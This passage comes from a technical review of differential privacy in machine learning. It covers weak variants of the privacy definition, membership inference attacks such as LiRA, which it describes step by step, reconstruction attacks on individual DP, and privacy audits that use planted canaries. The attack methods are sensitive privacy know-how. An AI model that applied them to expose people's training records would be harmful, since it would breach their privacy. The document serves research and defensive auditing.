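| 13.76 | 51.2 | 4.23 | 0.5 | 7% | 5.3% |
| 6.99 | 125 | 12.3 | 1 | 14% | 5.6% |
| 1.06 | 8,421 | 37,722 | 10 | 71% | 7.8% |
| 0.44 | 44,770 | 350 million | 100 | 92% | 8.9% |

In the fourth row, the same noise level gives an epsilon of 8,421 under naive composition and 10 under RDP, and the attack succeeds equally often whichever epsilon the trainer reports.

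The original experiment also found similar leakage at very different epsilons. Four of the logistic regressions that Jayaraman and Evans trained on CIFAR-100 lost about half their accuracy. Their epsilons were 100 under both naive and advanced composition, 10 under zCDP and 1 under RDP. The Yeom attack exposed between 122 and 152 members in each.

Erlingsson and colleagues also found that the gap between zCDP and RDP in the experiment arose mainly because the RDP calculation included the protection that comes from sampling random batches, while the zCDP calculation ignored it. The difference between the two definitions contributed little to the gap.

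The attack results also give a lower limit on the true epsilon. For the model in the fourth row, Erlingsson and colleagues derived a limit of 0.04 from the attack's advantage. The rule that TPR is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times FPR, plus delta, gives a tighter limit from the same attack, $\ln(7.8/5)$ or about 0.44, which is still far below the RDP figure of 10.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because both accept that less noise means more leakage and that a tighter analysis permits less noise at a fixed epsilon. A hospital that switches from naive composition to RDP can keep its noise and report a lower epsilon, without changing the model's privacy. Or it can keep its epsilon and reduce the noise, which makes the model more accurate but leaks more. Jayaraman and Evans measured leakage under the second choice, which trainers make when they aim for a particular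 epsilon.

This makes epsilons from different methods hard to compare. At an epsilon of 10, Erlingsson and colleagues' Purchase-100 model had 3% of the non-private accuracy under naive composition and 71% under RDP. A rule such as "never exceed 10" therefore becomes more permissive each time the accounting improves.

zCDP and RDP average over the algorithm's random noise, but they give large losses extra weight and must hold for every pair of adjacent datasets, so the guarantee also covers the patient at greatest risk. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) cites the experiment as a demonstration that relaxed definitions allow more leakage, and misleadingly describes zCDP and RDP as limiting the average privacy loss instead of the worst case.

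### A delta that permits publishing records

Delta can weaken a guarantee far more than a change of accounting can. Mironov distinguishes two ways an algorithm can exceed epsilon under the same (epsilon, delta) guarantee. The privacy loss may exceed epsilon by a little with probability delta, and by a lot with a much smaller probability. Or the algorithm may reveal the secret completely with probability delta.

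CheXpert has 224,316 chest X-rays, so the common delta of $10^{-5}$ is more than twice one over the number of records. An algorithm could therefore publish two randomly chosen X-rays in full, exposing at least one patient every time it ran, and still satisfy DP with an epsilon of zero and this delta.

DP-SGD fails in the milder way. In the example of 10,000 noisy sums, the chance that the privacy loss exceeds 10 is about 1 in $10^{21}$. The relaxed definitions zCDP and RDP are also stricter in one respect than ordinary DP with a delta above zero, because they rule out the publishing algorithm. Under either definition, an output that is impossible without a patient's record must also be impossible with it, and publishing the patient's X-ray violates this requirement.

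### Protecting records but not people

*Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) calls protection for each record event-level and protection for each person user-level. Under pure DP, epsilon adds up over a person's records, so ten records with an event-level epsilon of 2 give a user-level epsilon of up to 20.

Suppose a phone reports every day whether its owner has a certain illness. It gives the true answer with probability 88% and the false one otherwise, which corresponds to an epsilon of 2. An attacker who sees one report is right 88% of the time. If the owner's health doesn't change, an attacker who takes the majority answer from ten reports is right 99.8% of the time.

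Apple collected noisy data from its customers' devices, with epsilons between 6 and 43. According to Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, it avoided adding up the epsilons by treating one person's data from different days as independent, an approach they call "severely flawed".

Protection for groups of records is weaker when delta is above zero, because delta grows exponentially with the size of the group. Bun and Steinke note that the guarantee becomes meaningless for groups of about $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ records. With a delta of $10^{-5}$, that is 11 or 12 records at an epsilon of 1, but only one or two at an epsilon of 8.

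For instance, consider an algorithm that raises an alarm with a probability that depends on how many X-rays of one particular patient are in the data:

| X-rays of the patient | Probability of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.9% |
| 3 | 99.96% |

The change between consecutive rows is always small enough for an epsilon of 8 and a delta of $10^{-5}$, so the algorithm satisfies the definition for each X-ray. But it almost always detects a patient with three X-rays, which is fewer than the CheXpert average, and it has no false positives.

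zCDP does not collapse in this way. Bun and Steinke prove that $\rho$ grows with the square of the number of records, so a person with ten records has a $\rho$ 100 times as large. That is still a steep price. In the example of the noisy sums, epsilon would rise from 5.3 to about 98.

The remedy is to define adjacent datasets as differing in all of one person's records. This usually needs more noise, or a limit on how many records each person can contribute.

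### Protecting only the labels

Label DP treats two datasets as adjacent if they differ in the label of one example. It suits problems where the rest of each record is public. An advertiser, for example, may know which advert a website showed but not whether the visitor clicked it.

Label DP protects only the labels. An algorithm that published every chest X-ray in full and ignored the diagnoses would satisfy label DP with an epsilon of zero, because changing a diagnosis would not change its output. Label DP also does not hide who is in the dataset.

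It is less clear how well label differential privacy protects the labels themselves. In *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tried the simplest possible attack, running the trained model on the public part of each training example and taking its prediction as the label. At an epsilon of 0.1, this recovered up to 96.2% of the labels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and up to 86.9% of those in CIFAR-10.

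These figures mostly reflect how well the models recognise digits and objects, rather than a severe leak at a very small epsilon. The same models correctly labelled about 97.0% and 87.6% of new images, whose labels they had never seen. An attacker could make the same attack with any other good model.

Wu and colleagues therefore compare the attacker with the best possible guesser who knows the general relation between images and labels but has not seen the model. They prove that label DP limits the attacker's gain over this guesser to

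$$1 - \frac{2}{1+e^{\varepsilon}},$$

which is the same as the tightest limit on membership advantage under pure DP. It is 0.05 at an epsilon of 0.1 and almost 1 at 8, so a large epsilon leaves the labels with almost no formal protection either.

The attack got close to 97% of the labels right on a large log of online adverts, but at moderate epsilons it did worse than the baseline guesser. Most people do not click on adverts, so high accuracy on such data is weak evidence that the model has leaked anything.

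This comparison may not reassure the hospital. If a good model can predict a diagnosis from an X-ray, publishing the X-rays also reveals most of the diagnoses. Label DP makes sense only when the public part of a record, and anything others can infer from it, is harmless to disclose.

### Protection that fades with distance

Metric DP replaces the idea of adjacent datasets with a measure of distance $d$. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, it requires

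$$\Pr[M(x)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon\, d(x,x')}\Pr[M(x')\in S].$$

The guarantee weakens as inputs become less similar, so very different inputs may be easy to tell apart. Suppose an app reports a user's location with an epsilon of 1 per kilometre. For two houses 100 metres apart, the probability of any report can differ by a factor of at most about 1.1. For two towns 20 kilometres apart, the permitted factor is $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. The app can therefore hide which house the user is in while revealing the town. The user may want this, but not if they are trying to hide a job interview at the town's only large employer.

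The meaning of epsilon depends on the unit of distance. Changing kilometres to metres turns an epsilon of 1 into 0.001 without changing the app.

*Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models* (Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) applies metric differential privacy to training. Ordinary DP-SGD adds noise that is equally likely to point in any direction. The paper's method measures distance by the angle between gradients and adds noise that favours directions close to the true one, in the hope that the model learns more from each step. An angle cannot exceed 180 degrees, or $\pi$ radians, so the permitted factor is at most $e^{\pi\varepsilon}$ per noisy direction, whereas in the location app it is limited only by the size of the map.

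Because the epsilons of the two methods are not comparable, Faustini and colleagues compared the methods by attacking models trained with each. Membership attacks on their fine-tuned language models were of little use, since such attacks rely on overfitting. Attacks that reconstruct sentences from gradients allowed a better comparison. Neither method did better against these attacks in every setting, although directional noise gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy in some.

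### Protecting only the dataset at hand

Ordinary DP has to hold for every pair of adjacent datasets, including datasets that nobody has collected. Individual DP compares only the actual dataset with versions of it that differ in one record. This seems reasonable, since those are the comparisons that concern the people in the data. It also allows much less noise, because the noise can depend on how much one record could change the answer in that dataset.

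*Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy* (Protivash, Durrell and colleagues, 2022) shows that this choice of noise reveals the data. Suppose an attacker asks whether more than 40 patients are in their sixties, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the true number is 60, changing one record cannot change the answer, so the system adds no noise and returns exactly 1. If the true number is 20, it returns exactly 0 for the same reason. One record can change the answer only if the true number is 40 or 41, and then the system adds noise and returns something like 37.2.

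An attacker who sees a noisy answer therefore learns that the count is 40 or 41, which is more than the answer without noise would have revealed. The attacker can find the exact count by moving the threshold, and every patient's age by narrowing the age range. Protivash and colleagues extend this attack to all the columns of a table and reconstruct any dataset with more than two records, at any epsilon above zero. A smaller epsilon makes the attack easier, because larger noise is easier to spot.

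Adding some noise to every answer doesn't solve the problem, because the amount of noise still depends on the data. Under bootstrap DP, a related definition with a similar weakness, an attacker can learn every distinct record in the dataset, though not how many times each occurs.

Protivash and colleagues cite a group of economists and statisticians who asked the US Census Bureau to stop using DP and suggested that mechanisms of this type might be a sensible alternative. Individual DP satisfies both composition and post-processing, the two properties that make ordinary DP convenient to work with, but these properties do not prevent an attacker from recovering the entire dataset.

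## How well do membership inference attacks work on privately trained models?

The limits in the earlier sections apply to every possible attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. A real attacker has to choose a method, and the methods have improved greatly since 2017. Early experiments on private models used weak attacks, so their results may understate what a current attacker could learn.

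### Loss thresholds and shadow models

The simplest attack is the loss threshold of Yeom and colleagues, which labels a record a member if the model's error on it, or loss, is below a fixed cutoff. It takes one query and no training. Because some records are harder than others, a single cutoff mistakes easy non-members for members and misses hard members. For example, a model can have a low loss on a sharp, typical X-ray it never trained on and a high loss on a blurred one it did train on.

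Shokri and colleagues' shadow-model attack replaces the cutoff with a trained network. The attacker first trains shadow models that imitate the target. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model trained on, they can label its confidence scores "in" or "out" and train the network to tell the two apart. They usually train a separate network for each class the target predicts.

The shadow-model attack can pick up patterns that a single loss value misses, but it still treats all records in a class alike. In *Stolen Memories*, Leino and Fredrikson (2019) found that it often did little better than a "naive" attack that labels a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. On a CIFAR-10 network trained without differential privacy, the shadow-model attack was 68.4% accurate and the naive attack 66.6%.

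### Looking inside the model

Leino and Fredrikson's attack requires the model's weights, which anyone who downloads a published model has. In their example, a face-recognition network was trained on a photograph of Tony Blair against a bright pink background. The network recognised Blair by his face in new photographs, but in the training photograph it relied on the pink background, which helped only with that picture. An attacker can detect this difference by inspecting the network, but not from the answer "Tony Blair" alone.

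To find such features, the attacker trains comparison models on other data from the same population and looks for features that the target model uses differently. A record that contains many features the target relies on unusually heavily is probably a member. In a deep network, the attacker repeats this at every layer and combines the results, which works better than using any single layer.

On the CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy only slightly, to 70.9%. It did more to improve how well the attack's confidence matched the truth. By labeling only the highest-scoring records as training data, Leino and Fredrikson reached a precision of at least 75% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, even though that network did almost as well on new digits as on its training digits. Raising the shadow-model attack's threshold sometimes lowered its precision.

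### Why average accuracy misleads

An attack can have respectable accuracy without reliably identifying any members of the training set. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 network on 25,000 images, with standard precautions against overfitting, and ran the loss-threshold attack on it. The attack was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack treats as the most likely members, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, every image was a non-member, so the attack could show that some images were not in the training data.

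Average accuracy can also hide a few fully exposed records. An attack that is always right about 0.1% of people and guesses at random about the rest is 50.05% accurate, the same as an attack that barely beats a coin toss for everyone.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%. This measures the share of members an attacker can identify while misclassifying at most one non-member in 1,000. It ranks older attacks differently than accuracy does. On CIFAR-10, the loss threshold had 59.4% accuracy and a TPR of 0.0%, while an attack by Long and colleagues that makes confident guesses only about unusual images had 53.5% accuracy and a TPR of 2.2%. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) had proposed precision instead, but Carlini and colleagues prefer TPR and FPR because precision depends on the share of candidates that are members, which is often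 unknown.

Even the TPR at a low FPR is usually an average over many records. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which the average TPR was 4% at an FPR of 0.1%, but the highest TPR for a single record was 99.9%.

### LiRA, step by step

Carlini and colleagues designed the likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, to do well at low false positive rates. It judges each record against that record's own history in other models:

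1. Draw many random training sets from the population and train a shadow model on each, so that half of the models train on the target record and half do not.
2. Find the confidence $p$ that each shadow model gives to the record's true label, and convert it to a score, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Confidences pile up near 0 and 1, but these scores roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on the record (mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$, variance $\sigma^2_{\text{in}}$) and another to the scores from models that did not (mean $\mu_{\text{out}}$, variance $\sigma^2_{\text{out}}$).
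4. Compute the score $s$ that the target model gives the record, and take the ratio of the two densities at that point:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}.$$

5. Answer *member* if $\Lambda$ is above a threshold, which the attacker raises to get a lower false positive rate.

For example, suppose the target model is 99.3% confident in the correct diagnosis for each of two X-rays, which gives both a score of 5. A loss threshold would treat them identically. The first X-ray is unusual. Shadow models that trained on it have an average score of 5, and those that did not have an average of 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The ratio is $e^{4.5}$, or about 90, which is strong evidence of membership. The second X-ray is easy, and the averages are 5.2 and 5, with the same standard deviation.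 Its ratio is 0.98, which is almost no evidence either way.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test can have a higher true positive rate than the likelihood ratio test at the same false positive rate. LiRA only approximates this test, because it reduces the model to one score and assumes that scores are normally distributed. A better attack may therefore exist.

Against models trained without privacy protection, LiRA with 256 shadow models detected 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 0.3% for the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, which has fewer examples of each class, the figures were 27.6% and 1.6%. Carlini and colleagues also tested LiRA by adding its parts one at a time. A separate threshold for each record raised the CIFAR-10 figure from zero to 1.7%. The converted scores and normal distributions raised it to 5.6%. Querying the model on mirrored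 and shifted copies of each image, which the network had also seen in training, raised it to 8.4%.

Access to the model's weights did not help LiRA much. Carlini and colleagues tried replacing the model's confidence on each record with the norm of its gradient on that record. The attack then ranked records slightly better overall, but did no better at low false positive rates.

Training the shadow models takes most of the compute. One CIFAR-10 model took about six minutes, so 256 of them take roughly a day, and the same models serve for every record in the dataset. For a large model, this much training could be impractical. An "offline" version of the attack uses less compute. It trains only models without the target record, and measures how unlikely the target model's score would be if the record were a non-member. The attacker can train those models before choosing whom to attack. The offline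 version detected 7.1% of members on CIFAR-10, not far below the full attack's 8.4%.

The attacker doesn't need to know exactly how the trainer built the target model. Using the wrong network design for the shadow models reduced the TPR against one publicly available CIFAR-10 model from 5% to 4%. Shadow models trained on entirely different images worked as well as ones whose training data overlapped with the target's, as long as the images came from the same source.

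RMIA (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2024) needs far fewer shadow models. The attacker divides the target model's confidence in a record by the average confidence of a few shadow models, which corrects for the record's difficulty. The attacker then computes the same ratio for many other records from the population and answers *member* if the target record's ratio is higher than most of the others. Estimating an average takes much less data than estimating two whole distributions, so RMIA can work with only one or two shadow models.

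### The first tests on private models

In *Membership Inference Attack against Differentially Private Deep Learning Model* (2018), Rahman and colleagues ran the shadow-model attack on networks trained with DP-SGD. They trained each CIFAR-10 network on 15,000 images, with a delta of $10^{-5}$, and built 34 shadow models. At an epsilon of 1, the attack was right 50.8% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 52.4% at an epsilon of 2, 56.3% at 4 and 58.3% at 8.

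The networks that were protected at small epsilons were also inaccurate. Without privacy, the network classified 73.7% of new images correctly. With privacy, its accuracy was 25.3% at an epsilon of 1, 45.0% at 2, 60.7% at 4 and 68.1% at 8. On MNIST, raising epsilon from 1 to 8 increased attack accuracy from 50.7% to 60.0% and the network's own accuracy from 75.7% to 93.2%, compared with 97.0% without privacy. Rahman and colleagues concluded that a private network resists the attack only when it is too inaccurate to be useful.

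The higher attack figures are open to doubt. Rahman and colleagues attribute the attack's success to overfitting, but at an epsilon of 8 their CIFAR-10 network was only half a percentage point more accurate on its training images than on new ones. Their MNIST results also contradict each other. At an epsilon of 8, they report an average F1 score, which combines precision and TPR, of 0.832, but with equal numbers of members and non-members, an attack with an average accuracy of 60% cannot have an average F1 score above 0.8.

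Leino and Fredrikson tested their white-box attack on nine medical, financial, census and image datasets at epsilons of 0.25, 1, 4 and 16. The attack became much weaker as epsilon fell. At 16, however, it did about as well on three datasets (breast cancer tables, diabetes tables and face images) as it had against models trained without DP. On all three, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, gave better protection than DP and reduced the model's accuracy less.

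The result is a good reason not to assume that a large epsilon is beneficial, but it is weaker than it sounds, because the attack on the two medical tables was only about 52% accurate even without DP, which left almost no leakage to remove. The face data is a more serious test, since the attack on the unprotected network was 61.9% accurate. Training with an epsilon of 16 cut that network's accuracy from 84.2% to 46.3% without giving much protection.

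Some of the experiments in which DP seemed to work are no more informative. The private CIFAR-10 networks had an accuracy of about 10% at every epsilon, so, like the least accurate models of Jayaraman and Evans, they had learned almost nothing that could leak. A table of German credit records was the only dataset on which an epsilon of 16 provided a good defence with almost no loss of accuracy (69.8%, compared with 70.1% without DP).

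### LiRA against DP-SGD

LiRA, a stronger attack, found very little leakage from models trained with noise. Carlini and colleagues trained small CIFAR-10 networks with three clipping limits and three amounts of noise. They measured the attack by its AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. With a clipping limit of 10, the AUC was 0.674 without noise and 0.517 with a noise multiplier of 0.2, even though that multiplier gave an epsilon above 5,000. At a multiplier of 0.8, which gave an epsilon of 8, the AUC was between 0.500 and 0.503 for all three clipping limits.

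An epsilon above 5,000 provides no meaningful guarantee in practice, so the noise protected these networks far better than the guarantee required. In some settings, it also reduced accuracy only slightly. With a clipping limit of 5, the small amount of noise lowered the network's accuracy from 78.5% to 77.1% and the attack's AUC from 0.644 to 0.525. Clipping alone also gave some protection. With a limit of 1 and no noise, the AUC was 0.527, although the network's accuracy was only 61.3%.

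DP-SGD's clipping and noise both make LiRA's two distributions harder to tell apart. Clipping limits how far one record can move the model, which brings the distributions' averages closer together, and noise spreads out the scores in both. In the example above, if the unusual X-ray's averages were 2.5 and 2 instead of 5 and 2, and the standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, even a high score would be weak evidence that the X-ray was in the training data.

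At an epsilon of 8, the attack on the private networks was close to guessing, but the guarantee alone does not explain this. The Gaussian curve for that epsilon and a delta of $10^{-5}$ permits a TPR of about 8% at an FPR of 0.1%, which is close to the 8.4% that LiRA achieved on CIFAR-10 without privacy.

These private networks were not very accurate, however. At an epsilon of 8, the best had an accuracy of 61.3%, whereas De and colleagues later reached 81.4% at the same epsilon. Carlini and colleagues found that more accurate networks were generally easier to attack, so their result may not hold for the best private models. They also called their evidence on weak privacy guarantees preliminary.

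Later experiments with LiRA and its successors support the finding. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) attacked models trained with an epsilon of 8 and a delta of $10^{-5}$, using 128 shadow models in most cases. Its attacks include variants of LiRA for attackers who do not know the trainer's settings. No attack came close to the maximum TPR that DP permits, even when that maximum accounted for every pair of epsilon and delta that the training run satisfied. The paper concludes that an epsilon of 8 is enough to defend against these LiRA variants.

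*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) compares LiRA with three newer attacks on four benchmark setups, with 64 shadow models and 32 repetitions. At a noise multiplier of 1.0, which gave epsilons of about 6 to 9, all four attacks performed close to random guessing. The newer attacks do not seem to exploit any weakness in DP-SGD that LiRA doesn't.

Results were less reassuring in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) challenge, where teams attacked models that several sites had trained jointly on genetic data with DP-SGD. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that at an epsilon of 200, LiRA detected none of the members of one site's data at an FPR of up to 1%. An ensemble attack, which combines several signals of membership, detected 30.8%, so testing with LiRA alone would have made the model look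 safe.

At an epsilon of 10, neither attack detected any members, even at an FPR of 3%. But the test had only 13 members and 103 non-members, so the 30.8% was just four people. Detecting none of the 13 does not prove that an attack is harmless, because an attack that detects one member in five would still miss all 13 about 5% of the time.

Some recent evidence on tabular data comes from decision tree ensembles trained with DP by a method other than DP-SGD. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) applies LiRA to these models with 100 shadow models. The attack did no better than guessing at epsilons from 0.001 to 1. However, epsilons this small already give a strong guarantee, and on three of the datasets the attack also failed against trees trained without DP.

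| Study | Data | Epsilon | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1 | Shadow models | 50.8% accuracy |
| Rahman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 | Shadow models | 58.3% accuracy |
| Leino and Fredrikson | Nine tabular and image datasets | 16 | White-box | On three datasets, about as accurate as without DP |
| Carlini and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Above 5,000 | LiRA | AUC of 0.517 to 0.527 |
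| Carlini and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 | LiRA | AUC of 0.500 to 0.503 |
| *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* | Fine-tuned image models | 8 | LiRA variants | TPR not close to the theoretical limit |
| *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* | Four benchmark setups | About 6 to 9 | LiRA and three newer attacks | Close to guessing |
| *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* | Genetic records | 200 | Ensemble | 30.8% TPR at 1% FPR |
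| *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* | Genetic records | 10 | Ensemble and LiRA | 0% TPR at 1% FPR |
| *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* | Several datasets (tree models) | 0.001 to 1 | LiRA | Guessing |

### How far to trust the measurements

Recent work has found errors in how researchers usually measure these attacks. Each shadow model should ideally train on fresh data from the population, but in practice researchers train each one on a random half of a single dataset. The training sets overlap, so the models are too similar and their scores vary too little. Jälkö and colleagues show that sampling half of the data can make the measured variance half its true value. If a record's "in" and "out" scores are truly one standard deviation apart, this error raises the measured AUC from 76% to 84%.

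Jälkö and colleagues propose dividing the measured variance by the share of the data that each model leaves out. This can overcorrect, because some of the variance comes from randomness in training rather than from sampling the data. DP-SGD adds noise during training, so the simple correction may work poorly for private models. A more careful version estimates the two sources of variance separately, but requires training shadow models on samples of at least two sizes.

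Combining scores from different records causes another error. Measuring the TPR of a single record at an FPR of 0.1% takes thousands of models, so researchers usually pool the scores of many records and set one threshold for all of them. The average FPR is then correct, but some records may have a much higher FPR than others. In experiments on census records and images, Jälkö and colleagues found that pooling overstated the average TPR per record. They correct this by rescaling each record's scores by the mean and standard deviation from models not trained on it. With this change, 64 shadow models gave nearly the same result as a reference calculation with 4,096.

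Jälkö and colleagues do not describe the models they tested as private. Both errors made leakage look larger in their experiments, so the errors give little reason to doubt the results showing that attacks on DP-SGD perform close to guessing. But they could mislead a researcher about which of two defences protects better.

LiRA may also exaggerate the risk from ordinary models. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that reducing overfitting, or starting from a pretrained model, made the attack much less successful without making the model less accurate. Comparing DP-SGD with a badly overfitted network therefore overstates the benefit of DP, because the trainer could get some of the same protection from these measures alone. The same paper reports that repeated runs often flagged different records at extremely low false positive rates, although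 the overall ranking of records stayed informative. A single run of LiRA may therefore not be reliable enough to identify particular people.

These experiments also make the attacks look weaker than they could be, because most of them average over ordinary records and give the attacker only one finished model. Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, report that offline LiRA detected 12.2% of deliberately mislabelled CIFAR-10 images under DP-SGD at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 97.0% without a defence. Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, show that an attacker who sees several successive versions of a model can detect a planted record more reliably than one who sees only the last. A hospital that updates its published network every few months gives attackers such a series of versions.

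## How close to the theoretical limit can an attack come?

Most of the attacks in the last section targeted ordinary records, but DP has to protect even the record that is easiest to detect, so privacy audits look for such a record. In the strongest audits at large epsilons, attacks have shown leakage equivalent to between two thirds and four fifths of the proven epsilon, but they relied on powers that few real attackers have. Audits find much less leakage when the training data and starting weights are ordinary.

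### How an audit works

An audit turns the definition of DP into an experiment. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, set out the procedure that most later audits follow:

1. Choose a dataset and a canary, which is a record that the auditor plants in the training data because it should be easy to detect. A mislabelled image is a common choice.
2. Train many models on the data with the canary and many without it, using fresh noise each time.
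3. Run a membership attack on every model and count how often it answers *member*.
4. Calculate the smallest epsilon that is consistent with those counts.

The last step reverses the limit that DP places on the true positive rate:

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

Here TPR and FPR are shares of training runs, with the same canary throughout, rather than shares of different records.

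Suppose a hospital trains 1,000 models with a canary X-ray and 1,000 without it. The attack flags 400 models from the first group and 2 from the second, so the TPR is 0.4 and the FPR is 0.002. Their ratio is 200, which gives an epsilon of about 5.3. A delta of $10^{-5}$ barely changes this estimate.

This estimate depends heavily on the two false alarms. One false alarm would have given an epsilon of 6.0, and four would have given 4.6. Auditors therefore replace both rates with cautious values from Clopper–Pearson intervals, which use the exact binomial distribution. With 95% confidence, the TPR here is at least 36.9% and the FPR is at most 0.72%. The lower bound on epsilon falls to $\ln(0.369/0.0072)$, or about 3.9. The hospital can be 95% confident that its training procedure does not satisfy DP with an epsilon below 3.9 at this delta. The audit puts no upper limit on epsilon, because a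 better attack might give a higher lower bound.

Some audits plant several copies of a canary to make it easier to detect. The resulting bound applies to the whole group, so Jagielski and colleagues divide it by the number of copies to get a bound for one record.

### Why large epsilons are hard to audit

Even a perfect attack can certify only a limited epsilon. If the hospital's attack flagged all 1,000 models with the canary and none of the others, the true FPR could still be as high as 0.37%, so the lower bound on epsilon would be about 5.6. Ten times as many runs would raise this bound by only 2.3, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of runs.

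A perfect attack would need about 80,000 training runs with the canary and 80,000 without it to certify an epsilon of 10. Carlini and colleagues needed six minutes to train one CIFAR-10 network. At that rate, the training would take nearly two years on one machine.

Auditors can avoid this cost by assuming a form for the trade-off curve between TPR and FPR. If the curve is Gaussian, a single point on it determines the rest:

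$$\mu \ge \Phi^{-1}(\text{TPR})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}).$$

With the same cautious rates as before, the hospital's 2,000 models give a $\mu$ of at least 2.11. At a delta of $10^{-5}$, this corresponds to an epsilon of about 10.7, compared with 3.9 without the assumption. The highest epsilon that a perfect attack could establish rises from 5.6 to about 36.

The extra leakage comes from extrapolation. The hospital measured the attack at a moderately low FPR and inferred how well it would work at FPRs too low to measure. Modi and colleagues prove that this inference can be wrong when training uses random batches or when the attacker sees only the final model. In their simplest example, a record has a 50% chance of entering the only training batch, and otherwise has no effect on the model. No output can therefore be strong evidence that the record was absent from the dataset, whereas a Gaussian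 curve would allow such evidence. The Gaussian curve fits many real training runs well when the attacker sees every step, but an audit that relies on it is not valid for every algorithm.

An attack usually gives each model a score and answers *member* if the score is above some threshold. Many auditors try every threshold on the same set of models and report the highest bound, which is partly due to chance. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 audits of a Gaussian mechanism for each of several settings. At most 5% of the bounds should have exceeded the true value, but in one setting 19.4% did.

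One valid alternative is to choose the threshold on some of the models and calculate the bound on the rest, as Jagielski and colleagues did. Dorseuil and colleagues recommend a version that rotates through five groups of models and corrects for having five chances. The valid methods they tested gave bounds above the true value less than 1% of the time, so these methods are more conservative than necessary. This accounts for some of the difference when a corrected bound is lower than the published one.

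### From poisoned images to crafted gradients

Jagielski and colleagues tested an attacker with fairly modest powers, who could add poisoned examples to the training data and query the finished model. Existing poisoning attacks worked badly because they rely on examples with very large gradients, which clipping shrinks. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, a standard attack gave a lower bound on epsilon of at most 0.11 even when the trainer clipped gradients but added no noise, which makes the true epsilon infinite.

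The improved attack looks for a direction in which the model varies little between training runs and plants examples that push the model in that direction, so that even a small push is detectable after clipping. In the settings tested, the attack gave lower bounds on epsilon about ten times as high as those from earlier methods and within about a factor of ten of the proven epsilon. Better accounting had already reduced the proven epsilon of DP-SGD by a factor of more than 1,000, and the audits showed that another reduction of that size was impossible.

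Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, gave the attacker more power in stages to find out which powers mattered. The weakest attacker saw only the finished model's predictions. Stronger ones could see intermediate models or choose the canary's gradient. For models trained on MNIST with a proven epsilon of 2, the attack that combined all these powers gave a lower bound on epsilon that matched the proven value.

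This result means nobody can prove a much smaller epsilon for DP-SGD in general without restricting the attacker. The bound was well below 2 for attackers under realistic restrictions. Surprisingly, the final model alone was almost as useful to an attacker as access to the intermediate models.

An attacker who can dictate a gradient can put the canary's whole permitted gradient into a single weight, then check how far that weight has moved. If other examples hardly affect the weight, only the noise hides the canary. An ordinary X-ray produces a gradient that is spread over many weights and changes in size and direction as the model learns. Outsiders cannot dictate gradients when one hospital trains a model on its own computers, but a dishonest hospital can when several hospitals train a model jointly and each sends in its own gradients.

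The 2021 result required many training runs and left open whether the proven epsilon is tight only for artificial, worst-case datasets. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) addressed both problems by using what the auditor knows about the privacy mechanism, including its approximately Gaussian trade-off curve. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated this audit on a CIFAR-10 network with crafted gradients. At proven epsilons of 4, 8 and 16, the original method gave average bounds of 3.11, 6.83 and 14.08. With valid threshold selection, these fell to 1.84, 5.38 and 11.95. At a proven epsilon of 1, the bound fell from 0.54 to 0.04.

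### Attackers who see only the final model

Two later audits came close to the limit without seeing any intermediate models. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) observed that the privacy proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting weights, so they chose weights that made the canary as easy as possible to detect. At a proven epsilon of 10, their audit gave lower bounds of 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10 with training sets of 1,000 records, and 6.48 and 4.96 on the full datasets.

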